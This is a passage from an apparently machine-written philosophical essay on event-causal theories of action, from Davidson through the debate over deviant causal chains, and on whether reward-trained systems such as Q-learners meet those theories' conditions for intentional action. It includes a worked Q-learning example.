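# Event-causal accounts of agency and whether reward-trained artificial systems satisfy them

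## The question: when is behaviour an action, and what is a reward-trained system?

When a person raises an arm, they are doing something, but an arm can also go up without the person doing anything, as when someone tickles a sleeper and the sleeper's arm jerks. The two movements can look exactly alike, and much of the philosophy of action concerns what distinguishes them. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that a person's arm goes up from the fact that the person raises it. According to *Remarks on the “Thickness” of Action Description* (2022), philosophers often credit this passage with prompting the modern search for the ingredient that makes a movement an action.

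Event-causal accounts of agency hold that behaviour is an action when states and events involving the agent cause it in the right way. The best-known version, the standard theory, grew out of Donald Davidson's work in the 1960s. It takes the causes to be beliefs, desires or intentions that make the behaviour reasonable from the agent's point of view. Philosophers now ask whether the behaviour of reward-trained artificial systems, from programs that play simple games to language models, has such causes.

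Some philosophers reject the subtraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* lists several, including Elizabeth Anscombe, who think any attempt to build action out of simpler parts must fail. Those who do attempt it have more to explain than the sleeper's twitch. In an example from the same entry, Larry went to Gus the barber because he wanted a haircut, and a theory of action has to say what sort of explanation that "because" introduces. It also has to cover things people do without meaning to. Someone who intentionally turns on a light may unintentionally alert a burglar, and alerting the burglar is still something that person did. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard conception, unintentional actions depend on intentional ones, so a theory should explain intentional action first.

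The theories use a few ordinary words in fairly strict senses. An event, such as a door closing or a person noticing the rain, happens at a particular time. A state, such as knowing the way home, lasts over time. A belief is a state that represents things as being a certain way, and a desire is a state that inclines its owner to bring something about. For example, Larry desires a haircut, which is his end, and believes he can get one by going to Gus's, which is his means. Philosophers say that this desire and belief together rationalise his trip to Gus's, meaning that they show what made it worth making from his point of view, even if it was foolish.

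Intention is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject distinguishes three forms: a writer can intend to finish an essay by the end of the month, type with the further intention of producing an opening sentence, and type the words intentionally. Davidson at first thought that having an intention was just having a suitable desire and belief. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that it also requires being settled on acting. A person can want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist will get them clean, yet stay at home for years because they haven't settled on going. In *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, Sinhababu lists the features that Bratman thought a theory must capture: intentions control conduct, have inertia, and prompt further reasoning (someone settled on seeing the dentist goes on to work out which bus to take). Sinhababu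 defends the older view, arguing that desires and beliefs can explain all of these features. Both sides can accept that to intend something is to be settled on doing it.

### Senses of "agent"

An agent is a being that acts, but "acts" has broader and narrower senses. In the broadest sense, anything that causes something acts, so a fire acts on the log it burns. Ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird act in some sense in which the fire does not. In the narrowest sense, an agent is a being capable of intentional action, such as phoning a friend or knitting a sweater. The standard theory tries to analyse this narrowest sense. One objection is that the theory requires too much, since some simple creatures seem to be agents without having beliefs or desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a defender can grant this and present the theory as an account of intentional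 agency only.

Engineers use the word "agent" differently again. In reinforcement learning, they define the agent as whatever part of the set-up learns and selects outputs, and the environment as everything else. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, notes that the environment often includes parts of the agent's own body. This definition of an agent requires no beliefs or desires, so a table of three numbers can qualify.

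Some researchers want a notion of agency with more content. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and argue that how much of it a rock, a thermostat or a robot has can be measured only relative to a frame of reference. This definition still differs from Davidson's. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) concedes that the AI community uses "agency" in a markedly different sense from the one used in discussions of human behaviour. In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) recommends that legal doctrine as a framework for analysing AI agents.

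Engineers call every reinforcement learner an agent, but that is no evidence that any of them is one in the philosopher's sense. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that these systems are agents in a minimal sense, which marks the most basic distinction between agents and everything else. His claim leaves aside the planning, emotion and reflection on motives that characterize human agency. Whether such an argument succeeds depends on how the systems learn.

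### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training in which a system adjusts its behaviour to gain more of a numerical signal, called the reward, over time. At each step the system receives a description of its situation, called the state, and produces an output, which engineers call an action in a technical sense. The environment then returns a reward and a new state. A chess program might receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the game ends.

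A reinforcement learner is not told which output would have been correct, whereas in supervised learning, such as training a network to label photographs, every training example comes with the right answer. The reinforcement learner's outputs also help determine which states it encounters next, so an output that brings no reward now may lead to a large reward later.

The rule that turns states into outputs is the policy. It can be a short lookup table or a large neural network. Training aims at a policy that brings in as much total reward as possible, and engineers usually count later rewards for less, by means of a discount, γ, between 0 and 1. The quantity to maximise is then the expected value of

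R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes at once, 9 if it comes a step later and 8.1 a step after that.

Many learners also keep value estimates, which are learned numbers for how much future reward a situation or an output is expected to bring. Value can differ from reward. In Haas's example, drinking coffee may be rewarding in itself and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding has a high value because it is a step towards drinking the coffee.

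Haas uses a weather forecast to explain one way a system can learn the value of grinding when the reward comes only later. Suppose Monday's forecast gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday. One could wait until Saturday and correct Monday's method according to whether it rains. But if Tuesday's forecast gives only 60%, there is already reason to lower Monday's figure. Temporal-difference learning works in this second way, correcting each estimate against the one that follows it.

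Q-learning is a widely used method of this family. It keeps an estimate Q(s,a) for each state s and output a, and after every step it applies one rule:

new Q(s,a) = old Q(s,a) + learning rate × [R + γ max Q(s′,a′) − old Q(s,a)]

R is the reward just received and s′ is the new state. The term max Q(s′,a′) is the highest estimate among the outputs available in s′, or zero if the episode is over. The bracketed expression is the error, which is a new estimate of the step's value, based on the reward and the prospects from s′, minus the old estimate. The learning rate sets how much of the error the system corrects in each update.

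The same rule also works at a larger scale, as in Butlin's example of DQN, a 2015 system that combined Q-learning with a deep neural network and reached human-level performance on Atari video games. Its states were the pixels on the screen, its outputs were joystick moves, and its reward came from the game score.

### The two-route learner

A much smaller case shows the arithmetic. A learner starts each episode in state A, where it has two possible outputs, Left and Right. Left gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Right gives a reward of 0 and leads to state B, where the only output, Up, gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The discount is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5 and every estimate starts at 0.

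The first time the learner goes Right, it gets no reward and arrives in B, where the only estimate is still 0. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so Q(A,Right) stays at 0. Going Up then gives a reward of 10, and Q(B,Up) rises halfway to 10, reaching 5. On the second pass, Right again gives no reward, but the estimate at B is now 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and Q(A,Right) rises by half of that, to 2.25. Up again gives a reward of 10, and Q(B,Up) rises to 7.5.

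| Passes through B | Q(A,Right) | Q(B,Up) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| In the limit | 9 | 10 |

Each time the learner tries Left, the estimated value of Left rises, first to 0.5, then to 0.75, and on towards 1. The estimate for Right approaches 9. Right earns no reward itself, but it gets credit for the 10 that comes one step later. If the discount factor were below 0.1, Right would be worth less than Left.

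The learner must reach B more than once. Suppose it tries Left first and then always produces the output with the higher estimate. Left is at 0.5 and Right at 0, so the learner keeps choosing Left and never finds the 10. A single pass through B would not change this, because Q(A,Right) would still be 0 afterwards. Engineers therefore build in some exploration, for instance by making one output in ten random. After two passes through B, the estimate for Right is 2.25, which is more than Left can ever reach.

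A learner of this kind is model-free. At the end of training it holds three numbers, close to 1, 9 and 10, and at A it compares the first two. The 9 doesn't record that Right leads to B or that the points are at B. Some model-free systems store only a policy, such as going Right at A. A model-based learner stores what the 9 leaves out, which is the state that follows each output and the points each output earns. At A it calculates 1 for Left and 0.9 × 10 for Right, and goes Right. The two learners behave identically here, and would behave differently only if the task changed, such as by changing the number of points at B.

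Psychologists make a related distinction between goal-directed control, in which an animal's behaviour depends on a representation of the outcome and its value, and habitual control, in which a situation triggers behaviour that was previously rewarded there. Dung applies the same distinction to artificial systems in *Understanding Artificial Agency*.

The reward signal changes the stored numbers in both learners during training, but it does not itself pick the output. If the engineers stop the training and cut off the signal, the model-free learner still goes Right at A, because 9 is still more than 1. The reward is therefore only the most obvious of several candidates for a desire in such a system.

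### What hangs on the answer

Whether such systems act matters for blame, because to blame something for an outcome is to treat the outcome as its doing. Acting is not enough for blame, since toddlers do things on purpose long before anyone holds them responsible, and Dung treats acting on moral reasons as a special form of agency that agency in general does not require. The question also matters for moral status. On theories of welfare that say getting what you want is good for you, a system with desires could fare well or badly, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of accounts of belief and desire allow language agents, which are systems built around a language model, to have both. Most practically, the answer helps predict what a system will do. If a desire for some outcome drives the system, it should try another route when one is blocked. If a situation merely triggers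 an output that was rewarded in the past, the output should persist for a while after it stops being useful. Dung connects agency in this way to the question of when AI systems might seek power.

None of this presupposes that the systems are conscious. Dung deliberately separates agency from consciousness because consciousness is hard to study, and if agency depended on it, every claim about agency would be just as hard to settle. Dung leaves open the possibility that some forms of agency require experience. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats intentional agency as one question within the larger question of free will, and a system could have intentional agency without having free will. For example, a person who hands over a wallet at gunpoint acts intentionally and for a good reason, but many people would hesitate to say that the person acts freely.

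## The event-causal theory of action from Davidson onwards

In the early 1960s many philosophers were convinced that a reason for acting could not be a cause. In an example from *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude. These philosophers held that this "because" did not introduce a cause, since causes involve laws of nature, which people learn by induction, and Gilbert can know why he is kneeling without any record of his past kneelings. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, traces this argument to Wittgenstein's *Blue and Brown Books*. The collection's first essay, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", published in 1963, did more than any other work to overturn the consensus. Davidson granted that we can explain what people do without knowing any law about it, but denied that this keeps their reasons from being causes.

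### The reason one has and the reason one acts on

Davidson thought that giving someone's reason for an action shows something the person saw in it. An agent's primary reason for an action, under a certain description, consists of a pro attitude towards actions that have some property and a belief that the action, so described, has that property. By a pro attitude Davidson meant any attitude that favours actions of some kind, including desires, urges, moral principles, economic prejudices and passing whims. The agent need not think the action worthwhile. A man can have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and not believe, even as he gives in to it, that it is worth doing.

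Someone who wants the light on has a general want that any of countless movements would satisfy. Ferrero points out in *Intention* that only the belief refers to the particular action, so the belief is needed to connect the general want with this flick of this switch.

A reason can rationalise an action without explaining it. Larry wanted a haircut and believed he could get one at Gus's. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, he also wanted a bottle of cream soda and believed Gus sold it. Each pair of attitudes would make the trip reasonable from Larry's point of view, yet he may have gone for the haircut and not for the soda. Since both reasons fit the trip equally well, Davidson argued that the difference is that one of them caused him to go. This led to his second thesis, that the primary reason for an action is its cause.

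The same thought explains how people can be wrong about their own reasons for acting. In one of Davidson's examples, you poison Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. You may sincerely believe that you are acting out of mercy and be mistaken, even though you do want to spare him pain and poisoning him would do that. If acting for a reason required only having the reason and acting in line with it, you could not be mistaken in this case.

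This is an argument by elimination, as Davidson acknowledged. He held that, without a satisfactory alternative, causation was the best available account of the "because". A. I. Melden proposed one alternative, that we explain an action by placing it in its circumstances. When a driver nearing a turn raises his arm, we see that he knows he ought to signal and knows how, and so we see the raising of his arm as signalling. Davidson replied that this shows only that the driver had a reason to raise his arm. In the same circumstances and with the same knowledge, he might have been waving to a friend on the pavement.

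Philosophers now call the demand for a better alternative "Davidson's Challenge". Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon tried to meet it in 2016 without causes, by asking what the agent would have done had things been different. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Mary eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it even had it tasted bad, but not had it been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. This test works for Mary, but less well for the poisoner if either motive would have been enough on its own. She would then have poisoned Charles even without the mercy, and even without the malice, so neither fact determines which motive she acted on. A non-causal theorist could look for subtler facts of the same kind, but would still have to explain what makes them true. Saying only that the purposive structure of action does so leaves the "because" nearly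 as obscure as before.

### The logical connection argument

Melden objected more directly that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, as striking a match is distinct from the flame. He argued that wanting to signal a turn is not logically distinct from intentionally signalling one, because nobody who had no desire or intention to signal would count as signalling intentionally. Melden concluded that the link is logical and therefore not causal. Stuart Hampshire and Anthony Kenny used versions of the same argument.

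Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions, while causal connections hold between the things described. If A caused B, we can call A "the cause of B", and "the cause of B caused B" is true by logic alone, but nobody infers from this that A did not cause B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the plainer example of sunburn. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet the sun and the burn are still two separate things, and the sun causes the burn. Annette Baier, then writing as Annette Stoop, had pointed out similar flaws in 1962.

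Davidson added that the alleged logical link is often missing anyway. "I wanted to turn on the light" explains "I flipped the switch", but neither sentence follows from the other. He then supposed that wanting to turn on the light just meant being disposed to do whatever one believed would turn it on. The want would then explain the flipping in the way that solubility explains why a lump of sugar dissolves in water. That explanation has some content, since something placed in water might dissolve without being soluble in water, but it tells us much less than an account of the sugar's crystal structure would. He thought desires provide better explanations than solubility does because there is more than one test for them, including feelings and actions that they do not rationalise. The comparison suggests that if we infer a desire from a single pattern of behaviour, citing that desire does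 little to explain the pattern.

Two further objections concerned what causes are. Beliefs and desires are states, and some philosophers thought that only events could be causes. Davidson pointed out that we say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect, which is also a state. There must also have been a triggering event, such as a lorry driving onto the bridge, but actions usually have one too. The driver wanted all along to get home safely, and at some moment he noticed his turn coming up. Davidson thought it an exaggeration to call this noticing an experience, but it was an event, and it explains why the arm went up when it did.

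The other objection, from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, was that ordinary causal statements imply a generalisation, whereas saying that someone did a thing because of a threat does not imply that the same threat would produce the same action again. Davidson agreed that no strict laws link reasons with actions. His example was a hurricane, reported on page 5 of one newspaper's Tuesday edition, that caused a catastrophe, reported on page 13 of another's Wednesday edition. It would be absurd to look for a law relating events on page 5 to events on page 13, but a law does cover the case under some other description, which a physicist might supply. Similarly, the laws that cover Larry's trip may refer to neurons or chemistry rather than haircuts.

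According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now widely agree that the logical connection argument failed. Its failure shows only that reasons can be causes. The argument that they are causes still depends on the example of Larry and his cream soda.

### One action or several

In Davidson's 1963 paper, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Davidson held that the man does one thing, which we can describe in these four ways. Wanting the light on was his reason for flipping the switch, but not for alerting the burglar. If these are the same action, then the man must have acted for that reason, and intentionally, only under some descriptions of what he did. His action was intentional under the description "flipping the switch" but unintentional under "alerting the burglar".

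In "Agency" (1971), Davidson turned this into a test for action in general. A person is the agent of an event if and only if what the person did is intentional under some description. Davidson considered three ways of spilling coffee. In the first, you mean to spill it. In the second, you mean to spill what is in the cup, but you think it is tea. In the third, somebody jiggles your hand. Only the first is an intentional spilling of coffee, but the second is also your action, because you were intentionally emptying the cup and emptying the cup was spilling the coffee. The third is not your action. Mistakes such as misreading a sign are also actions by this test, because whoever misreads a sign is intentionally reading it.

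The test also determines how far an action's results can be attributed to the agent. If a naval officer fires at a ship he believes is the *Tirpitz* and sinks the *Bismarck*, then sinking the *Bismarck* is something he did. If a wave throws him against the firing button, the *Bismarck* still sinks, but sinking it is not his action. The first case illustrates what Joel Feinberg called the accordion effect. Once someone has done one thing intentionally, we can expand the description of what they did to include its consequences, however remote or unwelcome.

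Davidson insisted that when we describe an action by its effects, we extend only the description, not the action. When a queen pours poison into a king's ear and he later dies, she has killed him, but she had nothing further to do after moving her hand. The killing was the movement of her hand, described by its effect. Davidson concluded that we never do more than move our bodies, and that "the rest is up to nature". He used "move" broadly, to include standing still, deciding and computing.

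Davidson's account leaves some cases unclear. Ferrero imagines an electrician who flips the switch only to show that the circuit works. She foresees that the room will light up but doesn't care. Lighting the room is no part of her reason, but she knows it will happen, whereas she doesn't know about the burglar. Davidson's account does not say whether she lights the room intentionally. Another difficulty arises if the switch sticks, because then the agent hasn't flipped it. Ferrero suggests falling back on the movement of the finger, which the agent performed intentionally even though everything after it failed.

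Alvin Goldman rejected the idea of one action with many descriptions. In *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), he argued that flipping the switch, turning on the light and alerting the burglar are separate acts, each of which generates the next. His evidence included the way we use the word "by". John gets the light on by flipping the switch, but it is false that he flips the switch by getting the light on, and odd to say that he gets the light on by getting it on. Pfeifer (1989), in *Actions and Other Events*, sets out the resulting argument. Identity is symmetric, and everything is identical with itself. Since the relation that "by" expresses holds in only one direction, and never between an act and itself, two acts related in this way cannot be identical.

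A second argument uses Leibniz's law, which *Act individuation and basic acts* explains as the principle that identical things share all their properties. When Donald shoots and kills Alvin, his pulling the trigger causes the gun to fire, but it sounds wrong to say that his killing Alvin does. If pulling the trigger and killing Alvin have different effects, they are different acts. Timing raises a similar problem, since a victim may die long after the poisoner has finished, and it seems odd to date the killing before the death. Davidson found the question of when a killing occurs hard enough that he abandoned his first answer and proposed another.

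Pfeifer defends the view that there is one action, and the argument about the gun looks weaker on a second reading. "Donald's killing Alvin caused the gun to fire" sounds wrong, but "The act that led to Alvin's death caused the gun to fire" sounds fine and may well pick out the same event. The oddity could come from describing a cause by something that happened after its effect. Monroe Beardsley took a middle position in *Actions and Events* (1975). Goldman had distinguished four kinds of generation, one of which is causal, as when flipping a switch makes a light come on. Beardsley held that acts related causally are distinct, but acts related in the other three ways are not.

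The dispute over how to count actions can matter in court. Pfeifer quotes Beardsley on a woman in New Jersey who shot her boyfriend outside a bar. She received ten years for manslaughter and seven more on each of two other charges, possessing a deadly weapon and possessing it with intent to injure. Beardsley asked how the two possession charges could each deserve a punishment if they concerned a single action. Goldman, in *Action and Crime*, later defended his fine-grained counting against Michael Moore, a theorist of criminal law who identified every complex act with a bodily movement. But the counting does not affect whether a being acts at all, because Goldman and Davidson both require an intentional action. On Goldman's view an unintentional act counts as an act because an intentional one generates it, and on Davidson's because it is an intentional one under another description.

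### What intentions add

In 1963 Davidson thought that when we say James goes to church "with the intention of pleasing his mother", we are redescribing his churchgoing in terms of a pro attitude and a belief, not naming a state of James's called an intention. The theory needed no mental states beyond the pro attitude and the belief. Ferrero counts this economy among the merits of the early account, because it explains intentional action without any mysterious acts of will. He also points out that the account did not explain how people weigh conflicting reasons before they act, or how they guide activities that take a long time.

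By 1978 Davidson had abandoned the view that ascribing an intention only redescribes an action. Someone may intend to build a squirrel house and never start, in which case there is no action to redescribe, so the intention must be a state of the person. It is hard to believe that this state disappears once work begins. A person writing the word "action" intends, while still writing the "a", to write the "c" in a moment, and that attitude seems no different from the one she had before she started writing.

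Davidson went on to ask what sort of state an intention is. It cannot be a belief that one will do the thing. A man pressing hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may seriously doubt that the tenth will be legible, but if it is, he made it intentionally. Reasons for intending to do something also differ from reasons for believing that one will do it. A sailor who sees a squall coming has a reason to intend to shorten sail, but the squall by itself is no evidence that she will.

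Davidson also distinguished intentions from desires. Someone who wants something sweet favours an action insofar as it is eating something sweet, but the same sweet may be poisonous. To act, a person needs a judgement that takes the other considerations into account. Davidson therefore identified an intention with an "all-out" judgement that an action of a certain sort is desirable, given what the agent believes about how things will be. The judgement rests on these beliefs but does not include them as conditions. For example, someone who intends to eat a hearty breakfast tomorrow expects to be hungry, but he intends to eat a hearty breakfast, not to eat one if he is hungry.

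Other philosophers gave intentions a larger role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Myles Brand, Michael Bratman, John Bishop, Alfred Mele and Berent Enç are among those who think the theory needs intentions, whose role desires and beliefs cannot fill. On these theories, an intention keeps a plan in place until it is time to act, then starts the movement and guides it. Mele, for instance, requires that an intention both trigger and sustain the behaviour. Goldman, and later Fred Dretske, relied on beliefs and desires alone.

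The newer theories mostly keep the old steps and add an intention between them. In what David Velleman called the standard story, which he went on to criticise, a desire for an end and a belief about the means together cause an intention, and the intention causes the body to move. Davidson had already noticed the gap that the intention fills. Paul Churchland had proposed a law that anyone who wants something, believes that a certain action is the best way to get it, has no stronger contrary want, and knows how to perform the action and is able to, will perform it. Davidson objected that such a person may never put the want and the belief together, just as someone may believe the premises of an argument and never draw the conclusion.

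An intention would supply what is missing in such a person, but the example does not prove that intentions are a separate kind of state. The person may lack only an inference or, on Sinhababu's view, desires and beliefs of the right strength and content. Bratman's case is stronger for plans that extend over months, where something has to maintain a decision while the desires that prompted it come and go.

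### The conception and the theory

All these philosophers share the standard conception of action, on which unintentional actions depend on intentional ones. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the conception also holds that to act intentionally is, at least typically, to act for a reason. The conception itself does not mention causes, and Elizabeth Anscombe held it as firmly as Davidson did, though she did not think that reasons cause actions.

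On the standard theory, an action is intentional because mental states that rationalise it cause it in the right way. Melden could accept the standard conception while rejecting this theory, and Sehon still can. The difference affects what an argument about an artificial system can prove. Suppose somebody shows that nothing like a belief or a desire causes a chess program's moves. On the standard theory, the program does not move its bishop intentionally. If the standard conception is also correct, the program does not even blunder, since a blunder is something one does unintentionally in the course of doing something else intentionally. Someone who rejects the standard theory can accept the finding about causes without drawing either conclusion.

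Decisions look like a counterexample to the view that an action must be intentional under some description. A person who decides to go home can hardly have intended beforehand to decide to go home, because that intention would already have settled the matter. If deciding is never intentional, it is never an action, which is hard to believe. Mele replies that the person intended to settle whether to go. Deciding to go home and settling the question were the same event, so the decision is intentional under one description, as the switch-flipper's action was.

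The causal theory became dominant for several reasons. Davidson's Challenge gave philosophers a reason to accept it, and the failure of the logical connection argument removed what had seemed a decisive objection. Because the theory needs only states, events and ordinary causation, which every science already uses, it also appeals to philosophers who want to fit human action into nature without special powers or irreducible purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that many philosophers are dissatisfied with the main rivals, on which actions come from the agent as a substance or from uncaused acts of will. Davidson thought he had shown that intentional action requires no extra ingredient in the world, but he did not think he had defined it.

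*Reasons, actions, and the will* reports that people now often regard causalism as obviously true. The arguments for it show only that it is the best available answer to a question about the word "because", so it would lose some support if a good non-causal answer turned up.

### The five conditions

From these writings one can draw up a test. On the standard theory, a system's behaviour is an intentional action only if:

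1. the system has belief-like and desire-like states;
2. those states rationalise the behaviour, which is to say that they show what made it worth doing from the system's point of view;
3. those states cause the behaviour;
4. they cause it in the right way;
5. they belong to the system itself.

The first three come from the 1963 paper. The man at the switch wants light and believes that the switch will provide it, this desire and belief make flipping it reasonable, and they cause him to flip it. The fourth rules out deviant causal chains, in which the right states cause the right movement in an abnormal way. The fifth is easy to overlook because nobody doubts it in ordinary cases, but Davidson's definition requires both the pro attitude and the belief to be the agent's own. His coffee example shows why this is needed. If you jiggle my hand because you want my coffee on the carpet, a desire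 and a belief rationalise the spill and cause it, but they are yours, so the spilling is your action and not mine.

Davidson would accept all five as requirements but not as a definition, because he despaired of explaining "in the right way" without using the idea of intentional action again. Goldman would accept them too, but would count more acts wherever they hold. Brand, Bratman, Bishop, Mele and Enç would add to the first condition, since for them a system that had beliefs and desires but never settled on anything would lack the state that directly produces action. They would make that state the immediate cause in the third condition. Melden and Sehon would agree that an action must make sense given what the agent thinks and wants. They would reject the third condition, and therefore the fourth, which depends on it. They would accept the fifth, because on any view the reason that explains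 what Larry did has to be Larry's.

None of the five mentions flesh, life or consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory requires the right functional organisation, meaning that certain states would cause certain events in certain ways. The theory does not specify what the states are made of. It also does not require conscious deliberation. Davidson thought it enough that an agent has attitudes from which it could have reasoned its way to the action, whether or not it did.

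Davidson also held two views that would limit what counts as an agent. He thought that an agent must know what it is doing under at least one description, although Ferrero finds that he never made clear how this fits with the rest of his account. He also thought that only creatures with a language have beliefs and desires. This second view is about what it takes to meet the account's first condition, having beliefs and desires, and it needs a separate argument.

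## Causing the behaviour in the right way

In an example Davidson published in 1973, a climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so badly that his hands go slack. His desire and belief made loosening his hold reasonable from his point of view and caused his hold to loosen, so the case meets the first three of the five conditions. Yet he didn't let go intentionally, and he may never have chosen to let go.

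This is a deviant causal chain, which the fourth condition is meant to rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such chains the most serious problem for the standard theory.

In another case, which Roderick Chisholm described in 1966, a nephew intends to kill his uncle and inherit his fortune. While driving to the uncle's house, he accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew's intention led him to drive there and so helped cause the death he intended, but he didn't kill his uncle intentionally.

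The nephew was steering and accelerating on purpose, whereas the climber's loosening grip was not an action of his under any description. The two cases differ in where the causal chain goes wrong relative to a basic action, which is something a person can do without doing something else first. Raising a hand is usually basic, but signalling by raising a hand is not. In basic deviance, as in the climber's case, the chain goes wrong between the mental states and the basic action. In consequential deviance, as in the nephew's case, the basic action happens normally and the chain goes wrong afterwards.

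The two kinds of case can't be told apart by whether the odd events happen inside the agent's body. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, cites Ralf Stoecker's example of a man who injects himself with a useless drug to cure his nausea. He handles the needle so clumsily that the pain makes him vomit, and the vomiting cures him. Everything odd happens inside his body, but he injected himself intentionally, so his case belongs with the nephew's.

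### Matching the plan

The nephew's case seems easy to solve by requiring that things go according to the agent's plan. Jerome Shaffer proposed in 1968 that when an end requires some means, a person brings about the end intentionally only if they also bring about the means intentionally. The nephew did not run over the pedestrian intentionally, so he did not kill his uncle intentionally.

Keil points out that hardly anything happens exactly as planned, and most departures from a plan don't matter. He compares plans to novels. If Flaubert never mentions whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, there is no fact about it, whereas a real woman either has one or doesn't. Plans have similar gaps, and the world fills them in one way or another. In Daniel Bennett's example, a gunman misses his victim, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The gunman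 hadn't considered pigs, so it is hard to say which part of his plan the stampede contradicted.

One could add more detail to the plan, but Di Nucci (2013) replies in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* that a new fluke can satisfy the new detail. Suppose the gunman plans to kill by hitting the chest. The bullet hits the chest, a bulletproof vest stops it, and the impact knocks the victim onto a knife. Di Nucci directs this case at Alfred Mele and Paul Moser, who in 1994 required that an agent follow a plan. But their full analysis also requires, roughly, that events run much as the agent's evidence suggested or that the agent show a reliable skill, and the knife case meets neither condition. However, "much as" and "reliable" are matters of degree, so the analysis decides the knife and pig cases more clearly than the case of a lucky ricochet.

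Appealing to the agent's plan helps less in the climber's case, because most people have no plan for opening their hands. Even if the climber had one, his hands might still have gone slack in just the way he planned.

### Repairs for the climber

Adding an intention between the climber's desire and the movement is not enough, because he could decide to let go now and be so unnerved by the decision that he loosens his hold. Davidson saw that adding another want would not help either, because one could still ask how wanting to loosen his hold caused him to loosen it.

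Christopher Peacocke in 1979 and John Bishop in 1989 required the movement to depend on the content of the intention. In Bishop's version, if the agent had intended something different, the behaviour would have differed correspondingly. Someone calmly letting out two metres of rope passes this test, because she would have let out one metre if she had intended to. The climber fails it, because if he had intended to loosen only his left hand, the same fright would have made him loosen both.

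An agent should also respond to conditions while acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the climber would not have let go differently if the rope had been stickier, or changed what he was doing if he had realised that a safety latch fastened the rope to his hips.

These tests can give different results. A climber might have nerves so finely graded that intending to pay out an inch of rope frightens him into slipping an inch, and intending to pay out a foot frightens him into slipping a foot. His movements would vary with what he intends, but he would still be slipping. The sticky rope would show that he lacks control, unless his nerves also adjusted to stickiness. But if they adjusted to everything that a steady hand adjusts to, it would no longer be obvious that he lacked control, which suggests that sensitivity is close to what the definition needs.

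Keil objects that this repair goes beyond a causal theory like Davidson's, in which one event causes another however we describe them. Whether behaviour would have matched a different intention is a further fact, and the agent need not know it when deciding what to do. This is a good reason not to credit the repair to Davidson, but a weaker reason to reject it, since a theory of action can use facts about what would have happened.

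In 1984, Myles Brand required that there be no causal gap between the mental state and the start of the bodily process. The climber's fright falls in such a gap, so Brand's condition excludes the case. Bishop doubted that proximate causes make any more sense than proximate points on a line. Keil adds that ordinary intentional movements also involve a gap, so Brand would still have to specify what must not happen in it, which was the original question.

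Mele considered where in the motor system fright might disrupt the climber's movement. The climber's intention might never send a signal to his hands, or the signals might unnerve him before they reached the muscles. His fingers might even begin to open as he intended, but the feeling could then unnerve him so that he lost control of the rest of the movement. Mele argued that the climber does not perform the action of dropping his partner in any of these cases. He also imagined agents whose motor control shuts down whenever something interferes with normal guidance. Such agents could never let go as the climber does, but Mele left open whether human beings are built that way. Keil insists that "guidance" itself must be explained if the theory is to avoid assuming the agent's control over the movement.

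Schlosser, in *Bending it Like Beckham*, requires instead that the mental state cause the basic action in virtue of its content. The climber's intention causes fright, which loosens his grip, but on Schlosser's view the content of the intention does not explain why his hands moved that way. One worry is that ordinary actions also involve steps without content, such as nerve impulses. Schlosser answers that these belong to a lower level of explanation. At the level of everyday psychology, nothing like fright comes between a person's intention to raise an arm and the arm's rising.

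Torbjörn Tännsjö objected that even everyday psychology recognises such steps. When he kicks a ball, many of his leg movements are not responses to the content of his wish to kick it. Schlosser replies that these movements are parts of the kick, and a part of an action can't be its cause. That seems right about kicking. Di Nucci instead disputes the assumption that a fright without content of its own keeps the movement from being a response to the content of the intention. The climber is frightened by what he is thinking of doing, and an intention to retie his boot would not have frightened him.

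In *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, Magill holds that the immediate cause in cases like the climber's is the agent's awareness of the act, which he distinguishes from the intention. This makes it easier to see how the climber's thoughts could frighten him without controlling his hands. His desire and belief still play a causal role, since without them he would not have had such an act in mind. The content of these attitudes can therefore explain why he became frightened, but Schlosser needs it to explain which movement followed. On that reading, Schlosser's repair is close to Peacocke's and Bishop's.

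### Guidance during the movement

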